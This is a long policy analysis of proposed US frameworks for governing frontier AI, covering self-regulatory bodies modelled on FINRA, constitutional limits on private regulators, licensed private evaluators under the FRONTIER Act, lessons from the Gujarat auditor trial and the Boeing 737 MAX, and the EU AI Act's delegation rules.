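Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation that regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Nearly every firm that deals with the public has to join, and members' fees provide much of FINRA's income. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board.

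FINRA's staff draft each new rule and its board approves it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC has 45 days to decide, can extend this to 90, and can take up to 240 if it opens a formal review. If it misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. A few kinds of change, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them.

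FINRA also inspects its members. When its staff think a firm has broken a rule, the firm can settle the charge or contest it before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

An AI version would work in much the same way. The developers' body would write the hacking test and set the limit at break-ins to 40 of 100 networks, and an agency would approve both. A developer whose model broke into 45 would first argue its case to the body's staff, and could go to court only as the final stage of appeal.

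### How the SEC tightened its control

The SEC started with much less power over self-regulation. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. As the Cato Institute recounts, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became part of FINRA.

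Self-regulation worked badly where members' interests conflicted with their customers'. For decades, the New York Stock Exchange set minimum commissions, which stopped brokers from competing on price. The SEC ended fixed commissions on 1 May 1975. The same year, Congress made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change self-regulatory organizations' rules, write its own rules and enforce the law directly.

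The Cato Institute calls this shift federalisation and accepts that some of it was justified. But it took 41 years, and an AI body that put its members' interests before the public's could do serious damage much sooner. Congress would do better to give the supervising agency strong powers from the start.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas first proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April. In June, Google published a framework that adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". The following month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body, under federal supervision, to be operating before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. According to Thomas, the White House chief of staff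 was reviewing that plan. All these plans go further than the voluntary deal President Trump announced in the autumn.

OpenAI and Anthropic also published frameworks in June. OpenAI said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has the core expertise to build on. Anthropic called for a statutory power to block unsafe releases. That power would fit an ordinary public regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration, whose own officials are responsible for certifying new aircraft designs.

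Thomas complains that the other SRO proposals leave out most of the institutional details, and proposes a detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The supervising agency, built around CAISI, would control the membership threshold, because existing members would want to set it to their own advantage.

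Thomas would put two or three more independent governors than industry governors on the board. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants people the industry respects, but this gives the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. On a board with 10 industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five could keep out anyone with a reputation for being strict. Letting industry governors comment on candidates but not vote on them would be safer.

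The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the charge so that the industry could not underfund the body. Thomas argues that spreading the cost reduces each developer's financial leverage over the body. The reduction would be smaller for Google, which both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

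Technical staff would write the rules, and separate enforcement staff would inspect developers. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, far more than the government normally pays. Each developer would name safety officers, who could alert the board directly to new dangers. Thomas suggests the body could license the officers who sign off on safety tests. An officer who approved a false result from a hacking test would then risk losing the license, and an honest officer could take the license to another employer.

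### What a private body may do under the Constitution

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) has more power than a standards committee, so the private nondelegation doctrine's requirement of agency supervision matters more for an SRO. The Supreme Court set the doctrine's basic limits in two cases about coal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that required coal companies to follow wages and hours the largest producers had negotiated with mine workers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies regulate their competitors. An equivalent AI law would let the three leading developers agree on a hacking test and impose it on a start-up.

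Congress passed a new version of the law, and the Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under this approach, the leading developers could propose the hacking test as long as an agency made the final decision.

*Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case on telephone subsidies, also raised this issue. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private nonprofit to estimate the subsidy programme's costs and the telephone companies' revenues. The Court approved the arrangement because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and sets the payments itself. The challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work, but the Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely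 given".

A supervising agency could therefore satisfy the Constitution while giving the public little protection. If its staff could not tell a good hacking test from a bad one and approved whatever the developers sent, the developers would in effect be writing the rules, and the rules would probably still be lawful. Congress would need to fund technical experts at the agency, even though courts don't require it.

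### The horse-racing cases

Approval of rules is an easier legal question than enforcement. Courts disagree about whether a private body can also investigate and punish people, and the main cases concern horse racing.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, responsibility for national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Five of its governors come from outside the industry and four from within it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority and has 60 days to approve or reject each proposed rule.

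Originally, the FTC could reject a rule for conflicting with the Act but not for being bad policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down that arrangement in 2022. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules, in wording almost identical to the law on the SEC's power over FINRA. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits now agree that the rule-writing arrangement is constitutional.

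Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority can constitutionally enforce its rules. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's powers because the FTC can review every penalty from scratch and can make rules on how the Authority investigates. The challengers also had to show that the law could never operate constitutionally, because they had attacked it on its face.

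The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. Duncan (2026) wrote for the court that the Authority can investigate, demand documents, search property, fine people and seek court orders, all without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a penalty only after the Authority has imposed it, and the penalty applies in the meantime unless the FTC or its administrative judge suspends it. If the accused person settles, the FTC may never consider the merits. The FTC has no role when the Authority asks a court for an injunction.

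The opinion compares the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and issue tickets that the police can later cancel. Most people would say the club was enforcing the law. In a real case, the Authority's investigators searched a trailer where a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance. The veterinarian was fined $5,000 and banned from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the decision, and the FTC refused to review it.

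The federal government disagrees with the Fifth Circuit. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, give the example of a rule limiting how often a jockey may strike a horse. If the Authority watches a video of the race and decides that a jockey broke the rule, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so they argue that the Authority has only made a recommendation in that case. One lawful use of the enforcement powers would be enough to defeat a challenge to the law on its face.

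An AI body would do both kinds of work. An agency could check a complete recording of a hacking test to see whether the model broke into 45 networks, much as it could check the race video. Inspecting a developer's offices, training data and private messages is more like searching the trailer, because the agency could later cancel the penalty but could not undo the intrusion into the developer's privacy.

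The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026) asked the Court, on behalf of Oklahoma and others, to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The government asked it to take the Fifth Circuit case instead. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were pending on 8 September. An AI statute that followed the Fifth Circuit's stricter view would probably survive whichever side won.

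### When FINRA expels a member

FINRA has a better defence than the horse-racing body because the SEC has more control over it. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce rules, remove its board members for cause and withdraw its recognition. Duncan relied on these differences but expressed no opinion on whether FINRA's powers are constitutional.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The firm, Alpine Securities, had sued to stop FINRA from expelling it through a fast-track procedure. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle the issue. According to the Cato Institute, the ruling matters because expulsion can force a firm out of the securities business.

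The table applies these cases to the four main powers an AI body might have.

| Power | Closest case | Likely result | Safest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a hacking test and pass mark | *Sunshine Anthracite* | Lawful | The agency can change the proposal, and nothing binds developers until it approves |
| Test a model and report the score | *Consumers' Research* | Lawful if the score is only advice | The agency issues any order forcing a developer to provide access |
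| Fine a developer | The horse-racing cases | Uncertain | The developer owes nothing until the agency confirms the fine |
| Block a release | *Alpine* | Risky without prior agency review | The agency makes the decision |

Thomas would require every model to pass the body's safety tests before its developer could deploy it, even internally. The body could then keep a model off the market simply by not finishing its tests, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. This problem did not arise in *Alpine*, where FINRA had to act against a firm that was already in business. Congress could prevent the problem by giving the body a deadline and letting the developer go straight to the agency if the body missed it.

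A court might see a blocked release as less serious than an expulsion, because the developer could keep selling its older models. But a few months' delay could use up most of a model's commercial life, as could a few renewals of an emergency order.

### Is the body part of the government?

A private body's appointments could also violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. The clause applies only if the body is legally part of the government, which it can be even if a statute calls it private.

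The main test for whether a corporation is part of the government comes from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. A corporation qualifies if Congress created it by a special law, for government purposes, and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit held that the horse-racing Authority did not qualify. Its founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government does not choose its board. By contrast, the SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, and the Supreme Court has treated that board as part of the government.

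Thomas's AI body would probably be private under *Lebron*, since the supervising agency could veto its governors but not appoint them. A judge who followed a later Amtrak decision from 2015 would be more likely to treat the body as part of the government, because that decision also considered who defined Amtrak's mission, directed its daily operations and supervised its budget, and the agency would approve the AI body's budget.

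Giving an agency control over a private body's board and budget helps show that the body is subordinate, as it did in *Consumers' Research*, but it also makes the body look more like part of the government. If a court decided that it was, its governors would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires and, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, might lose their protection from dismissal. Thomas considers that protection one of the main reasons to choose an SRO.

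It would be safer for developers to set up the corporation themselves and for Congress to recognise it afterwards, as happened in horse racing. The agency could then control the corporation's rules and penalties, while the corporation would choose its own governors.

### Speed under supervision

The Cato Institute's main objection follows from these legal requirements. A private regulator that the government supervises loosely may use public power without answering to the public, while close supervision adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

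FINRA's timetable gives some idea of the delay. Suppose an AI body took 60 days to write a new hacking test and its supervisor then took 45 to 240 days to approve it. The whole process would take 105 to 300 days, during which OpenAI and Anthropic would release about 6 to 16 flagship models at their 2026 pace. The process would be much quicker than the four years a typical contested regulation takes, but not clearly quicker than the 180 days an agency took to finish a rule in the earlier hypothetical calendar for the FRONTIER Act.

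Congress could let new tests take effect as soon as the body filed them, as some FINRA filings do. This would be legally risky for a test that could block a release, because developers would have to follow a private rule before any official had approved it. It would be safer for the agency to approve the pass mark and a set of increasingly difficult tests in advance. The rule could require the body to switch to the next test once, say, three models had beaten the current one. The body would then be applying a rule the agency had already approved.

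The electricity grid already has a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes reliability standards for the companies that run the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a large substation in California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC finished in 77 days, but FERC took another six months to approve the standard.

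This supports both sides. The private body worked quickly once it had an order and a deadline, but government review took up most of the time between the order and the approval. FERC also took almost 11 months after the attack to issue the order. Under an ordinary SRO structure, somebody still has to notice a problem and decide that it needs a rule.

NERC was much slower to require power plants to prepare for cold weather. In February 2011 freezing temperatures shut down generators in Texas and neighbouring states, causing widespread blackouts. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection for equipment, but NERC relied on voluntary guidance. Ten years later another winter storm left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August, and they took effect in 2023.

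Industry capture alone does not explain the delay. FERC had the power to order a standard after 2011 and did not use it, and frozen gas equipment outside NERC's control contributed to the later blackouts. Still, power companies had an interest in avoiding the cost, and the voters who decide whether a proposed NERC standard goes forward are mostly from industry. An AI body might similarly move quickly on a cheap test and slowly on one that would delay its members' most profitable models.

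Thomas argues that without outside pressure, a self-regulatory organization's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for the power grid, to address a particular problem, but it can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and write the rule itself if the organization's response was inadequate.

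That threat would work only if the supervisor could write a decent hacking test itself, which a staff of only lawyers and accountants could not do. The supervisor would therefore need some of the expensive experts that an SRO is supposed to save the government from hiring, though fewer of them, because checking a test takes fewer people than building one.

### Why not a public regulator?

If the government needs its own experts anyway, Congress could put them in charge instead of an SRO. Thomas agrees that, in theory, a public regulator could have the same advantages as an SRO if Congress let it pay market salaries, funded it through charges on the industry, exempted it from the usual rulemaking timetable and put industry experts on its technical committees. But Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

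Thomas's argument is stronger for the whole package than for its parts, some of which government agencies already have. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges the banks for its work and sets its own pay. Export controls are already exempt from ordinary rulemaking requirements, and many agencies consult committees of industry experts. It is much harder to imagine Congress paying civil servants $1 million a year. But a bill to create an AI SRO would also be difficult, because it would have to make membership compulsory and create an exception to competition law so that developers could cooperate on safety.

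Independence from the president is another argument for an SRO. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most public regulators, but could not dismiss the governors of a private body. The president would still control the SRO's supervisor, which could reject the SRO's rules or write weaker ones. Thomas would restrict the supervisor's power by requiring it to give public reasons, allowing court review and limiting the subjects on which it could edit rules.

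If limits on the supervising agency stopped it from rejecting a lenient hacking test on policy grounds, they would recreate the defect that doomed the first horse-racing law. Requiring the agency to give reasons is safer because it leaves the final decision with the agency and makes political interference easier to see. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could therefore make it harder for a president to change AI safety rules quietly, but it could not lawfully take the final decision away from officials the president controls.

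A voluntary version could start sooner. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor an agreement among developers, with protection from competition law. The developers' body would write tests, CAISI would approve them, and the government would buy AI only from companies that met them. Such a body could show whether developers can agree on a serious test. A company that did not need federal contracts could still ignore the tests.

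### Several smaller bodies

The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to an agency that already deals with it. The body for hacking risks might report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. Federal agencies would either keep the power to punish developers or stop a release, or have to promptly review the bodies' decisions to do so before they took effect.

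A cybersecurity agency should recognise a poor hacking test more easily than the SEC would. Competing bodies might also discover better methods, and a mistake by one would affect fewer rules. The Cato Institute acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, so it wants a federal minimum.

The plan fits specialised AI products better than frontier models. A model that can write software, discuss viruses and act on its own would need approval from several bodies before each release, so it would have to wait for the slowest. If three bodies each finished on time in 80% of cases, and their delays were unrelated, all three would finish on time in only 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some failures would also fall under more than one body. A trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards may get it to help with both hacking and biological weapons, and each body might expect another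 to deal with it.

Technical advice can still be separated from punishment with only one SRO, which could design and run the hacking test while an agency decided whether to fine a developer or hold back its model. The Cato Institute also suggests fixed deadlines for agency review and a statute that specifies whether a developer may release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. Congress might, for example, give the agency 14 days to accept or reject the SRO's recommendation to block a model that broke into 45 of the 100 networks. Congress would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses that deadline. The public would bear the risk of the delay if the model were released, and the developer would bear the cost if it were held back.

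## Can licensed private evaluators keep safety tests up to date?

A self-regulatory organisation would still need its supervising agency to approve each new hacking test. The government could instead set the result it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license private evaluators to choose the tests and replace outdated ones. The FRONTIER Act calls these evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

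If every new model broke into all 100 simulated networks, an evaluator could build a harder set and start using it without waiting for a new regulation, committee vote or comment period. It could also keep the networks secret.

### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license several private regulators in each field, and every company covered would have to choose one. Because companies could switch, the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency and have a reason to invent better methods, including some that use AI.

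In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's paper as a main inspiration but proposes making participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. For example, if criminals used a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue the developer for ordinary negligence.

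Ball argues that the law already protects other basic technologies this way, since fraud victims can't sue the phone company. Without such protection, Ball expects judges and juries with no expertise in AI to write the first real safety standards. The comparison with phone companies is weak for hacking, because a model may supply most of the skill an attack requires, while a phone line only carries the fraudster's words. Ball also offers a narrower version that would protect developers only when the damage stayed below a limit, such as $500 million.

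Competition could lead developers to pick whichever body has the weakest requirements. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's license, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax body, because it could lose its own protection if another client caused a disaster. But this works only if developers believe the commission would revoke a license. Stripping several leading companies of protection at once would be a drastic step, and the commission might put it off until after a disaster.

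California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have put a similar plan into law by having the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says states are building voluntary markets for everyday risks such as unreliable business software, but argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for voluntary measures.

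The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a licensed evaluator, and it would protect the evaluator, rather than the developer, from lawsuits.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks of evaluators

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant for a license would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan listing its tests and methods, its staff's technical qualifications, any subcontractors, and its procedure for prescribing fixes and checking that developers make them. The plan would also explain how the methods will keep pace with frontier models, so the Under Secretary would approve a way of updating the tests as well as the tests themselves. The bill doesn't specify whether an evaluator needs fresh approval to change a test. Regulations that required it would bring back much of the delay that licensing is supposed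 to avoid.

A licensed evaluator would judge whether a developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and fixes keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This would include the risk from models that only the developer's staff use. The developer would have to give the evaluator unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules. The evaluator would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first.

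Once the developer had responded, the evaluator would have a week to give its opinion of the response. The developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

Evaluators would have to report dangerous findings faster. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have to report it within seven days. If a model's safeguards were so poor that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. The evaluator could not block anything itself, which helps keep the arrangement within the constitutional limits on private power.

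The evaluator also wouldn't have to assess each model before release. Developers could release several flagship models in the six months between regular reports. An up-to-date hacking test is little help if the evaluator runs it after customers have the model.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's license after finding any of the following:

- its plan was materially misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
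- it had lost its independence from the industry
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- models it had verified failed to keep risk acceptable
- it had broken its other duties under the Act.

An evaluator could keep its license when a model it verified fails, provided it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of, which would make it harder for the Under Secretary to see which ones matter.

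Supporters regard this flexibility as the bill's main strength. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when the 2025 paper appeared, says the bill avoids writing one testing method into law and lets competing evaluators improve theirs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball was also a fellow, says the bill draws on specialists' expertise and competitive incentives while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria.

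The same flexibility could leave a value judgement to private companies. Suppose one licensed evaluator fails a model's safeguards if the model breaks into more than 40 of 100 networks, and another allows 60. Both could claim to apply the Act's test that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk. A developer whose model broke into 45 would prefer the second evaluator, and by hiring it would choose how much risk the public bears. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting the pass mark, or a method for deriving it, in the minimum requirements for assessments.

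### Why results don't reveal a bad evaluator

Regulatory markets work best when the government can measure the outcome it wants. If private regulators oversaw self-driving cars, officials could count crashes per million miles and drop the regulators whose clients' cars crashed most often. Catastrophes caused by AI should be much rarer, so officials could learn little from an evaluator's record.

Suppose a careful evaluator's clients have a combined 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless evaluator's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is:

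- careful evaluator: 0.998^5 ≈ 99%
- careless evaluator: 0.98^5 ≈ 90%

The careless evaluator allows ten times the risk, but it would still have a 90% chance of finishing five years with a clean record. Smaller incidents would provide some warning, and Ball suggests lawmakers could eventually use incident counts to judge private regulators. Until there have been enough incidents for that, the government has to check the evaluators' work directly by testing some of the same models itself.

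Lawsuits could also discourage careless work, but the FRONTIER Act would largely rule them out. A licensed evaluator would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that suffered only financial losses would have no claim against the evaluator, even for wilful misconduct. Some protection may be justified, since few organisations would risk bankruptcy to test one model. But with immunity this broad, the main deterrents to careless work would be the possible loss of a licence and damage to the evaluator's reputation.

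### Who picks and pays the evaluator

The bill's July text lets each very large developer hire its own licensed evaluator and leaves conflict-of-interest rules for these evaluators to the Under Secretary. For the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, the bill itself bans financial ties between developer and auditor, as well as payments that depend on the result. But even an evaluator paid a fixed fee has a reason to please a developer that decides whether to hire it again.

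A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, studied 473 industrial plants whose owners had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For two years, about half the plants stayed under the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers changed four things at once:

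- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- they sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 52 violators in every 100 plants. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference held up when the researchers compared each one's reports under the two systems. Plants responded to the new system by polluting less.

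The trial cannshow which of the four changes mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI developer's safeguards. A frontier evaluator with a public reputation might also be more careful than a local pollution auditor. But an AI evaluator could favour a developer more discreetly than the auditors in Gujarat, who had to invent numbers. It could produce a reassuring score without falsifying anything by giving the model fewer attempts or weaker tools.

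The FRONTIER Act contains part of the remedy, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings. Congress could strengthen this by requiring someone the developer did not choose to repeat the tests for a random sample of assessments.

Trahan's November update to the bill could change its terms on evaluator access, who assigns evaluators and corrective action. The Gujarat results suggest that assignment deserves particular attention. An evaluator assigned by the government and paid through a central fund would have much less reason to please the developer. It would still need enough access to find problems, and the developer would need a duty to fix them. Fathom, which supports the July bill, also wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early.

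### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on other people's tests. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets employees of approved manufacturers do much of the checking. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

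The aircraft included new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. In 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work reported undue pressure.

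Congress changed the system that December but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee who does this work and assign them safety advisers. Managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical features of large aircraft.

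Licensed AI evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would work for separate organisations. But officials at the Commerce Department could know too little, as the FAA did. An official who receives a report that a model broke into 30 networks has to know enough to ask whether the testers switched off the model's safeguards, or whether the developer has since made it more capable. The FAA missed the change to MCAS despite decades of experience with aircraft, and a new AI office would begin with much less experience.

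### The evaluator market in 2026

Independent evaluators work on terms that developers have agreed to. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

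OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These agreements show that evaluators can work inside rival developers without the developers controlling every word they publish, but not that an evaluator could survive a serious dispute with a developer. No law required either company to offer this access, and each still decides whom to invite and what they may see. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a legal right to the access they need, though a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time.

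METR's presence in both companies also shows how few established evaluators there are. There are few customers too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* counts roughly five frontier labs. This makes it hard for evaluators to compete while each stays independent of any one client. If a rule barred evaluators from getting more than a quarter of their revenue from one developer, an evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from developers would need at least four clients. The table shows how many such evaluators five developers could support.

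| Maximum share of revenue from one developer | Each developer hires one evaluator | Each developer hires two evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 |

If there were only one or two evaluators, the Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke the license of one that used obsolete methods, because several developers might then have nobody to assess them. Grants, public contracts or more customers would let more evaluators stay in business. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* says mandatory third-party audits are rapidly becoming the standard in state law. Those audits could give evaluators a steady income, but checking that a company kept its promises takes different skills from judging whether the promises were good enough.

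The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed evaluators, their capacity and their independence, but it would not require the government to do the assessments if there were too few evaluators. Even if the Under Secretary wrote the licensing rules on time and licensed the first evaluator the same day, developers would have another year to hire one, so the first regular report might arrive about two years after enactment. ARI expects the private market to take years to set up.

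### Should the government go first?

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that government examiners do all the evaluation work until a healthy market of private evaluators exists. The FRONTIER Act has the same evaluator judge whether a developer follows its framework and whether that framework is good enough. Under ARI's proposal, the government could eventually share the first judgment with private evaluators because it is a technical matter, but would never delegate the second because it affects how much danger the public faces.

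ARI's plan has three phases, and each kind of risk would move through them separately:

1. The government examines every developer.
2. The government and a private evaluator chosen by the developer both examine it.
3. Two private evaluators examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

Evaluation of hacking risks could reach the second phase while evaluation of biological weapons risks stayed in the first. Before each move to a new phase, the regulator would have to certify that there were enough qualified evaluators. Developers would pay evaluators through a fund run by the regulator, evaluators would rotate, and a cap would limit the share of an evaluator's revenue from any one developer. Even in the third phase, the government would keep doing some examinations of every kind of risk so that its staff could still recognise poor work. Evaluators would lose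 their initial protection from lawsuits as the public came to depend on them.

This design includes most of what worked in Gujarat, and its permanent role for government examiners is a sensible response to what went wrong at the FAA. With so few developers, the government could probably examine them all at first. The Institute for Security and Technology says a government-run system could be faster and more independent at the industry's current size. ARI expects the government to need private help eventually, because more developers, models and types of risk will mean more work.

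To go first, a government must be able to hire good testers and let them work freely. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would also have to hire experts who could judge evaluators' plans, so licensing doesn't remove the need for expertise in government.

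Political pressure is another problem. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that officials at the government's AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about their independence. A president who wanted a popular model released could pressure government examiners, just as a developer could pressure an evaluator it pays.

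The second phase of ARI's plan guards against both, because two organisations with different funders examine the same developer. If the government's testers counted 45 networks that a model broke into and the developer's evaluator counted 30, ARI's rules would require a review of the difference. An evaluator that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

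## How does the European Union divide the work?

The European Union's AI Act divides rule-making among legislators, officials, independent experts and private committees. The Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code explains how to meet them. For other kinds of AI system, the Act relies on standards from private bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models and can change some numbers in the Act. The Act's basic duties can change only if the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers both agree.

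### What EU legislators may give away

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties, lets a law give the Commission power to amend or supplement that law's "non-essential" parts through delegated acts. The law itself must contain the essential elements and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case under an older procedure, the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential. The Council had used a power meant for details to adopt rules on sea patrols. These rules let border guards board ships, arrest people and take them to another country. The Court annulled them because they involved political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously interfere with people's rights.

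The EU rule is closer to Justice Gorsuch's test in *Gundy* than to the one US courts apply now, because it reserves some choices for legislators no matter how much guidance they give the Commission. The Commission could probably choose the test for a model's hacking ability. Legislators themselves would have to require developers to hold back dangerous models, and probably also indicate roughly how much danger is too much.

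Article 291 covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing it. A committee of national officials votes on the more important ones and can block them, but Parliament has no veto.

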